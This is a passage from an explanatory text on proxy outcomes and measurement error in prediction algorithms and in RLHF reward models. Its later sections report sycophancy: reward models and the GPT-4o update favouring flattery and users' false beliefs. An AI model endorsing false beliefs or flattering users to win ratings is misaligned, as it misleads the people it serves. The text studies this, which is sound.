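The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the table of 500 checks describes fields instead of articles, with the satellite's label in the rows and a ground survey of whether farmers burned their crops in the columns. In a new region without a survey, the satellite labels 50% of fields as burned. Under outcome stability, 70% of those fields and 4.3% of the others really were burned, which gives 37%. Under measurement stability, the satellite detects 87.5% of burned fields and wrongly labels 11.8% of the rest, so the true share is

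(0.50 − 0.118) / (0.875 − 0.118) = 50%.

At least one of the assumptions must be false here. If both held, the satellite would label the same share of fields as burned in both regions, but it labels 30% in one and 50% in the other.

Measurement stability is more plausible for crop burning, because the fire causes the smoke that the satellite detects. It could still fail if the new region has more cloud or the images come from a different sensor. Outcome stability may suit a score that predicts poverty from mobile-phone records, but it would fail if poverty changed without a matching change in phone use. The same problem arises in evaluations of aid. If a cash grant lets families eat better but does not change their roofs or lights, a satellite measure of consumption will show no effect, even if it predicted consumption well before the grant.

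A small random survey in the new region would show which assumption to use, and would also remove the need for either. Tests of how accurately models predict in new regions do not show this, because accuracy can fall under either assumption.

### What the correction recovers

Even an ideal validation sample removes only m − d, the error in applying the readers' definition, and leaves d − m*, the error in the definition itself.

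Because the two errors can offset each other, removing only the first can make an estimate worse. Suppose the readers used the earlier definition, which covers only federal policy, and that 28% of the articles would be positive under a definition that also covered state policy. The model's original figure of 30% was 2 points too high, perhaps because some of its "false positives" were articles about state taxes. The corrected figure of 24% is 4 points too low, and checking all 10,000 articles against the same definition would not remove that error.

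## Prediction algorithms trained on proxy outcomes

Hospitals, courts and employers use prediction algorithms to help decide who gets extra care, bail or a job interview. The systematic outcome error m − m* then directly affects who receives help or punishment. Developers usually test these algorithms against the recorded outcome, and an algorithm can do very well on that test while predicting the wrong thing.

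### Recorded diagnoses

A diagnosis enters a medical record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises the disease. Recorded diagnoses therefore reflect who gets care as well as who is ill. This is one way the errors Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned about can enter health data.

Suppose that 10% of people in each of two towns have diabetes, but doctors find 80% of the cases in one town and 50% in the other. The recorded rates are 8% and 5%. An algorithm that predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly will rate people in the first town as higher risk. If the health service uses those predictions to decide where to offer more screening, the first town will get it, and the difference in recorded rates will grow.

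The regressors are mismeasured in the same way. People who often see a doctor have more past diagnoses on record and are more likely to receive a new one. An algorithm can therefore predict recorded illness partly by identifying people who often see doctors.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case of a misleading proxy in medicine. It examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

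The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th percentile.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients for 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. All the patients had insurance. The table compares Black and white patients with similar scores.

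| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs well, and almost equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have found little sign of racial bias. But at the score that qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

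Both results are possible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since it depends on diagnoses. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the true difference in health was larger than measured. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings are a partial check because they measure severity directly. At any score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

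To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the proportion of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to achieve this change, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict.

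### Retraining on other outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data. The algorithms differed only in the outcome they predicted: total costs, the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each algorithm on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

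| Outcome used in training | Share of all costs | Share of emergency and hospital costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Emergency and hospital costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. The selected group also accounted for about 40% more of the illness, but less of the cost. Because the training method was the same, these differences come from the choice of outcome rather than the functional form.

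Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then planned to develop a new version of the algorithm together. Other researchers have since used the case to study how the choice of regressors, and the programme itself, affect predictions from a proxy.

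Cost was an understandable choice of outcome because the programme was partly meant to save money and much of the industry judged its algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care management works mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. Ideally, the algorithm would predict how much each patient would benefit from the programme. None of the three outcomes measures this, and using any of them assumes that patients with the greatest need will benefit most.

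### Why a better fit can make predictions worse

A more flexible algorithm would not have solved the problem, because the cost predictions were already accurate. A better fit to the records can even do harm, as it did in the earlier example of people who exaggerated their illness.

Suppose a health service wants to know how many hours of nursing patients need each week, but its records show only the hours they receive. Patients with no, one and two chronic conditions need 0, 1 and 2 hours on average, and the three groups are the same size. Because a clinic gives extra help to people with one condition, the recorded averages are 0, 1.6 and 2.

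| Conditions | True need (m*) | Recorded average (m) | Best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |

The best-fitting straight line is 0.2 + X. It misses every true average by 0.2, so its mean squared error relative to m* is 0.04. A flexible model that matches the recorded averages gives the true average for two groups but misses the other by 0.6, so its mean squared error is 0.12.

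Cross-validation in a large sample would select the flexible model because it predicts the records better. If the service then offered a home nurse to everyone with a predicted need above 1.5 hours, the flexible model would wrongly include all the patients with one condition, while the straight line would exclude them.

The straight line did better because true need is linear in X and the clinic's extra help is not. If true need had followed the recorded curve, the flexible model would have done better, even though the records would have been the same.

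### When an extra feature does harm

The same problem arises with regressors, or features. Developers often include every feature they have, assuming that useful ones will improve predictions and useless ones will do no harm. This is true for the recorded outcome in a large enough sample. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when it fails for the target outcome.

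Let m(X) be the average recorded outcome given the existing features, and m(X, Z) the average when the algorithm also uses a new feature Z. Write D = m(X, Z) − m(X) for the change that Z makes to a prediction. The error in predicting the target is m(X) − Y* without the new feature and m(X) + D − Y* with it. The difference between their squares is

D² + 2D·m(X) − 2D·Y*.

The middle term averages zero, because D averages zero at every X. Adding the feature therefore changes the mean squared error for the target by

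E[D²] − 2E[D·Y*].

For the recorded outcome, the same calculation gives a change of −E[D²], which is never positive. If the records are accurate, or contain only noise unrelated to everything else, then E[D·Y*] equals E[D²] and the feature improves prediction of the target by the same amount.

In general, the feature does harm if E[D·Y*] is less than half of E[D²]. For example, suppose Z raises the prediction by 1 for some people and lowers it by 1 for an equal number of otherwise similar people. The two groups' predictions then differ by 2, so the feature helps only if the average true outcome is at least half that, or 1, higher in the first group.

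The theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues covers the clearest case, in which D and Y* are unrelated or negatively related among people with the same X. Adding the new feature then makes predictions of the target worse, unless it leaves them unchanged. If Z is a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, a developer should leave it out when, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the target have opposite signs. The developer can estimate the first correlation from the data but usually has to assume the second.

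The calculation also applies to the nursing example, where D is the difference between the flexible model and the line. D is unrelated to true need in that example, so the entire 0.08 improvement in fit became extra error.

### Arrests as a proxy for offending

Courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Developers train these scores on later arrests, because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes.

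Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 200 residents, half of whom commit one offence every year while the rest never offend. Police catch an offender 50% of the time in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 25% of the time in the other. In the first year, police arrest 50 people in the heavily policed neighbourhood, leaving 50 offenders among the 150 residents without an arrest. They arrest 25 in the other neighbourhood, leaving 75 offenders among 175.

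| Arrest last year | Neighbourhood | Will offend next year | Police will arrest next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Heavily policed | 33% | 17% |
| No | Lightly policed | 43% | 11% |
| Yes | Heavily policed | 100% | 50% |
| Yes | Lightly policed | 100% | 25% |

Among people without a past arrest, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend than those in the other neighbourhood, because avoiding arrest under heavy policing is stronger evidence of innocence. But they are more likely to be arrested the following year, so an algorithm that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rank the two groups' risk of offending in the wrong order. It will also predict different risks for people with a past arrest depending on their neighbourhood, although they are equally likely to offend.

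Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make the same argument with a simulation in which arrests depend on behaviour and on where people live. Adding neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it worsened the prediction of behaviour when neighbourhood was only weakly related to behaviour.

They then used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. Since the data did not record true offending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same record, but the model with location was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

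The case for excluding location therefore depends on how closely policing follows crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite evidence that policing does not depend on crime alone. A study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets for the same amount of speeding. But speeding may be a poor guide to felonies, and location could still help predict some crimes.

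The health-cost case allows a test with a better measure of the target. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to train two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic characteristics. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, as well as more Black patients.

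Without past costs as an input, the model had to predict spending from illness. Leaving out past costs is a useful remedy if cost is the only outcome available. If a hospital has data on later health, training the model to predict health avoids using cost as a proxy.

### Decisions that affect the outcome

A care-management programme may change the recorded outcome. Nurses who see patients more often may order more tests, which raises costs and produces more diagnoses. The nurses may also prevent illness, which changes the target. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) develops a correction for such cases.

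Guerdan and colleagues began by re-analysing the health-cost data. Cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of all patients without high medical need, and for 64% of those in the programme. It missed 38% of high-need patients overall but only 13% of those in the programme. Guerdan and colleagues see this as consistent with closer supervision raising costs. However, the hospital selected patients largely by predicted cost, so high costs would have been more common in the programme even if it had no effect. Obermeyer and colleagues had also ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

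The method applies the earlier misclassification model separately to each decision. Let t be 1 if a patient joins the programme and 0 otherwise. Under decision t, the records turn a true no into a yes with probability uₜ, and a true yes into a no with probability vₜ. To estimate the true probability of a yes under that decision, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Estimate uₜ and vₜ.
2. Keep only the people who received decision t, and give more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. The weighted group then resembles the whole population.
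3. Fit the model with a corrected measure of error, which allows for the wrong records.

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proposed the correction in 2013. Suppose u is 10% and v is 30%. Each recorded yes then counts as 1.5 yeses and −0.5 noes, and each recorded no counts as about 1.17 noes and −0.17 yeses. Out of 100 true yeses, the records show 70 yeses and 30 noes. With unrounded weights, these records add up to 100 yeses (70 × 1.5 − 30 × 0.17) and 0 noes (−70 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.17). The same weights recover the true noes.

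Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 60,000 observations and five combinations of error rates. The task was to predict what the true outcome would be without the intervention.

| Training outcome and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True outcome, separate model for each decision | 77% |
| Recorded outcome, full correction with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Recorded outcome, full correction with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
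| True outcome, ignoring the decision | 60–62% |
| Recorded outcome, separate model for each decision | 51–75% |
| Recorded outcome, ignoring the decision | 47–56% |

Correcting only one problem usually left large errors, except when the recorded outcomes had equal false positive and false negative rates. The recorded probability is then above one half exactly when the true probability is, so a separate model for each decision classified people well without a correction for measurement error.

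The method makes the strong assumptions that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome, that people of every type have some chance of receiving either decision, and that error rates can vary with the decision but not with a person's characteristics. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption can be unreasonable, including in the health-cost case, where the error depends on race. They suggest combining their method with corrections that allow error rates to differ between groups.

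The analyst also needs outside information to estimate the error rates. As before, the lowest probability of a recorded yes equals the false-positive rate if some people have no chance of a true yes, and the highest equals one minus the false-negative rate if others are certain of one. Knowing the overall rate of true yeses can replace one of these assumptions.

In tests on data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, Guerdan and colleagues changed some outcomes at known error rates. Given these rates, the method estimated the effect of the lottery about as well as a model trained on the original outcomes. It did badly when they assumed that some people were certain to develop a chronic condition. The highest predicted risk among people who did not win was about 85%, so even accurate records would have appeared to miss 15% of cases. The method worked well when they instead combined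 the known overall rate with the assumption that some people had no risk. In practice, an analyst who cannot observe the target cannot check which assumption is right.

### Testing for a forbidden outcome

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston 2026) proposes a more modest check that does not require the true outcome. It tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcomes better than outcomes it should not predict, such as an applicant's race. Coston mentions St George's Medical School, which withdrew an admissions algorithm because it had reproduced past discrimination against women and racial minorities.

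The test takes an existing score and compares one forbidden outcome with one or more permitted ones:

1. Use part of the data to convert the score into a probability of each outcome, with a separate logistic curve for each.
2. For each person in the rest of the data, calculate how badly each probability missed. A common measure is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
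3. Rank the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted, and average the rank of the forbidden outcome across people.
4. Shuffle the ranks many times to see what averages would arise by chance. The algorithm passes if the forbidden outcome ranks significantly worse than chance.

When only one outcome is permitted, the test compares the two losses directly. A pass is evidence that the algorithm predicts the permitted outcomes better, but a failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

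Coston applied the test to a model that predicts from undergraduate grades and admission-test scores whether law students will earn above-median first-year grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of students and the best-predicted for 2%, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, which Coston trained to hide information about race, also failed.

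The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. If the scores were random numbers, the first step would give every student a 93% probability of being white. The log loss would be 0.07 for white students, compared with about 0.69 for an outcome that half of students have, such as above-median grades. Race would appear easier to predict than grades for 93% of students, so random numbers would fail the test too. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to adjust for differences in how common the outcomes are, but a lopsided outcome still appears easier to predict.

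The study also reports the *AUC* (area under the curve), which avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The original model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam, which supports Coston's concern about that model. The evidence against the second model is much weaker, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.16 with first-year grades.

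Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass the test for either forbidden outcome. For age, the p-value was close to 1, but the comparison again favoured the forbidden outcome because only about a fifth of the defendants were under 25, while nearly half were re-arrested. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.69 for age and 0.70 for re-arrest. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold Coston used to allow for two tests. This comparison is fairer because about half the defendants were Black, but the p-value is too close to the threshold to support a firm conclusion.

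Even a clear pass would show only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race. Coston stresses that re-arrest may still be a poor measure of crime. In the two-neighbourhood example, a score could predict arrests perfectly well and still rank people incorrectly by their risk of offending.

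## Human feedback as an outcome variable

Developers of prediction algorithms have to use records that hospitals and courts keep for their own purposes. Companies that build chatbots can instead create the outcome variable they need by paying people to judge a language model's answers. They then train the model on these judgements, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The judgements can contain the same kinds of error as other records, and training makes the model produce more of whatever the raters favour.

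### The reward model as a regression

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. The developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. Next, raters see two answers to the same question, or *prompt*, and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

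The second stage is a regression. The recorded outcome is the rater's choice, the regressors are the texts of the prompt and the answers, and the fitted function is the reward model, r. The usual functional form is the *Bradley–Terry formula*,

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

which is a logit curve applied to the difference between two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the standard fitting method, which is to choose the function r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

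The formula can be wrong. It gives each answer a single score, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. Real raters might even choose C over A most of the time, perhaps because each comparison draws their attention to a different quality. No set of scores could then fit all three comparisons.

Even with the right formula, a reward model may predict choices badly. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of choices from the AI company Anthropic. None reached an AUC of 0.74 using the text alone. Adding four features, including the answer's length and a toxicity score, raised the AUC to as much as 0.84. These features improve predictions of what raters choose, but whether they also help identify good answers depends on how they are related to quality, just as the value of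 knowing a defendant's neighbourhood depended on how it was related to offending.

### What the choices are supposed to measure

The target outcome is which answer is really better, but people disagree about what "better" means. It could mean the answer a rater would choose after checking the facts, the one that would serve the user better over several months, or the one the developer's written rules require.

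Raters may also understand their instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Asking the same rater twice would not reveal these differences, because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently.

They mainly argue that many ratings express no settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one RLHF dataset, a rater saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, a rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests that differed only in wording, both for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

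These are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. In the second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which one person had rated two prompts with the same meaning. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these cases.

The inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. Excluding them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though this does not show which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction rather than only adding noise. Part of the gap in scores may come from the scale, however, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

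One reply is that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn the 75%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply when the choice varies because different relevant considerations come to mind. They reject it when the choice depends on wording, or when there is no preference to learn. For greetings, the reply seems good enough, because arbitrary ratings will mostly average out and matter little. The reactor example is more worrying, because averaging scores will not help if technical wording makes dangerous requests look harmless to most raters.

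### Random flips

Suppose raters would choose A over B with probability p if they never made a slip, but they press the wrong button with probability e. The earlier misclassification formula, with both error rates equal to e, then gives the probability of a recorded choice of A:

q = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the flips do not change which answer in a pair wins more often. They only make the result closer. If e is 25%, a true preference p of 73% becomes a recorded preference q of 62%. The lead over 50% is half as large, so the developer needs about four times as many ratings to detect it.

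Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar result for methods that train a language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters with opposite correct choices. If the clusters are well separated and the sample is large, the trained model ranks almost all new pairs correctly unless e is close to one half. The required gap between e and one half shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons, so increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the gap to about an eighth. When the clusters overlap more, the same accuracy takes much more data. Im and Li cite concerns that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy.

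Flips can still cause wrong rankings between answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose the true scores of four answers are A = 5, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If e is 10%, no answer can win more than 90% of the time, so large differences in score shrink more than small ones. The five-point difference between A and D shrinks to 2.1, while each two-point difference shrinks to 1.4. The fitted scores therefore put A 2.1 points above D and B 2.8 points above D, which wrongly ranks B above A. This is a form error, and a developer who knew e could remove it by adding e to the formula.

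Flip rates that vary between answers are harder to deal with. Suppose users mark single answers as good or bad, and 80% truly approve of one answer and 60% of another. If the flip rate is 40% for the first answer and 5% for the second, the recorded approval rates are 56% and 59%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, note that ratings alone generally cannot identify such rates. Their solution uses a small number of trusted ratings:

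1. A neural network estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the probability that a user marks it bad when the true rating is good, and ν, the probability of the opposite mistake.
2. These rates convert each rating r, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true rating, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. The developer adjusts the network until the converted ratings match the trusted ratings of similar answers.
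4. The developer fits the reward model using the same kind of weights that Guerdan and colleagues used to correct medical outcomes.

If the estimated error rates are right, the last step is unbiased. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the method produced more accurate reward models than other data-cleaning methods did.

Which votes the method treats as noise depends on whose ratings the developer trusts. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable answers, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They suppose that the practical answer is better, so they count a vote for sympathy as an error. If the developer instead trusted raters who thought the user needed sympathy, the same method would treat votes for the practical answer as noise.

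### A steady taste for length or flattery

Now suppose that raters never press the wrong button, but they like long answers. Let s*(A) be the true quality of answer A and L(A) its length in hundreds of words. Raters choose as if every extra hundred words added half a point of quality. The difference in scores that explains their choices is then

[s*(A) + 0.5L(A)] − [s*(B) + 0.5L(B)].

This is still the Bradley–Terry formula, with r = s* + 0.5L. Given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, the developer will recover this r, including the full preference for length. The estimation error and the form error are both zero, so the only remaining error is systematic outcome error, which no specification test will detect.

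Suppose a concise answer is truly better by one point, but the other answer is 300 words longer. Raters with no preference for length would choose the concise answer 73% of the time, but these raters prefer longer answers and choose it only 38% of the time. Collecting more of their choices would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any function. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers that agree with the user get a higher average score than answers that correct the user if and only if the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction are positive. If the formula holds only approximately, a large enough bias toward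 agreement still has the same effect.

Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still get a lower average score. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 55% of the time, while a tenth wins only 1% of the time. The score differences, in log-odds, are 0.2 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average difference is negative.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction. They added a false belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and scored the answers with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30 to 40% of the questions.

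A reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its data, so these scores do not show that raters caused the problem. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same.

In the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. But in the controlled comparisons, people slightly disliked the five exaggerated features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices, while a strong reward model gave them higher scores, with an average correlation of +0.36 with its choices. The reward model probably used lists and technical terms as a shortcut because they often accompany good answers in the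 training data.

In the identity, such a shortcut is part of f̂ − m, the gap between the fitted function and raters' average choices, and more comparisons of the right kind can reduce it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, which reduced the rate at which reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. A preference that raters really have is part of m − m* instead.

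Some of the preference for longer responses may be justified, since a thorough explanation is often both longer and better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the effect of length from reward scores, but does not establish whether true preferences are independent of length. If they depend on length, a developer who removed the whole effect could introduce the opposite bias.

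Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful or distressing work could also bias raters' choices. If most raters shifted in the same direction, the reward model would learn the shift. The paper proposes an audit to test this but does not yet have evidence that it happens.

### Bias in a small share of cases

Feedback may be good in general but misleading on a few topics. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons a developer would then need. In a share α of contexts, which Gaikwad calls hard, the developer does not know which of two rewards is correct. Labels there favour one answer with probability ½ + ε. If γ is the loss from choosing the wrong reward, the expected loss after n comparisons is at least

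(γ/4) × exp(−4nαε × atanh(2ε)),

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The required number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to 1/α.

Knowing which contexts are hard greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If α is 1% and ε is 0.1, Gaikwad's method needs about 115 labels from hard contexts to reduce the expected loss to a tenth of γ. A developer who can recognise hard contexts needs to label only those 115, rather than the roughly 11,500 random draws it would take to find them.

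The calculation assumes that the two possibilities lead to different labels, but in Gaikwad's formal set-up they lead to the same distribution of labels. In the first world, A is better and raters favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε. In the second, B is better and raters favour the better answer with probability ½ − ε. Raters therefore choose A with probability ½ + ε in both worlds, and the developer cannot tell the worlds apart from any number of comparisons, even knowing which contexts are hard. The formula fits a different problem, in which raters in the hard contexts are right slightly more than half the time. For biased feedback, the developer also needs to know the direction of the bias.

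### What optimisation adds

So far the reward model has only scored answers. Using the scores to choose answers creates a further problem, because an answer can get a very high score either because it is good or because the reward model overrated it.

Suppose each candidate's score is S = V + U, where the true value V and the error U are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. Candidates with score S have an average true value of S/2, because V accounts for half the variance of S. The same fraction shrinks a regression slope when the regressor is noisy. The best of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6, so the chosen candidate's true value averages about 2.3. A developer who could observe V directly would find a candidate worth 3.2 on average. With only ten candidates, the best score averages 2.2 and its true value 1.1, so the score overstates the true value by more when there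 are more candidates.

The choice is still much better than picking at random. If U is independent noise, averaging nine ratings of each candidate would improve the choice by cutting the variance of U to one ninth, and the winner's true value would be 90% of its score. If U is a taste that all raters share, averaging their ratings does not reduce it.

Optimisation can do more damage when raters prefer something harmful. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result that ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training optimises for reward. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and raters choose such an answer over an otherwise equal correction 60% of the time. Endorsement then adds log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to the reward, and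 training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5^β.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers endorsing the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 87% |

A 60% preference among raters can thus become behaviour that the model shows 87% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less common where it scored correction higher.

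In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, but it can amplify the error when the reward departs from true quality.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

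The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, so the case does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

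Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. None of the evaluations required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

The user trial had the same weakness as cross-validation on the illness questionnaire, where people in the held-out data had also forgotten their illnesses. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will probably also like a flattering model in a trial. The testers were more useful because they were judging something closer to the target, although they could not say exactly what was wrong.

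*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a company statement that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this reading, the ratings may have accurately recorded users' immediate reactions, and the error was treating those reactions as the target.

### Noise and distortion in incentive pay

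Economists have studied the same problem in the design of pay. An employer who cannot observe a worker's contribution may base pay on a performance measure, which can be noisy or reward the wrong things.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyse two problems with tying pay to a measure of performance. Noise in the measure makes pay risky, and a worker who dislikes risk must be paid extra to accept it, so the employer should link pay less closely to the measure. When a job has several tasks, paying for one draws effort away from the others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best in such cases, even when the measure is objective and workers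 respond strongly to incentives.

George Baker developed the idea of distortion in papers published in 1992 and 2002. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the worker's output is worth a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the effort on each. Effort costs the worker (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The surplus, which is the value of output minus the cost of effort, is largest when both efforts are 1, where it equals 2 − 1 = 1.

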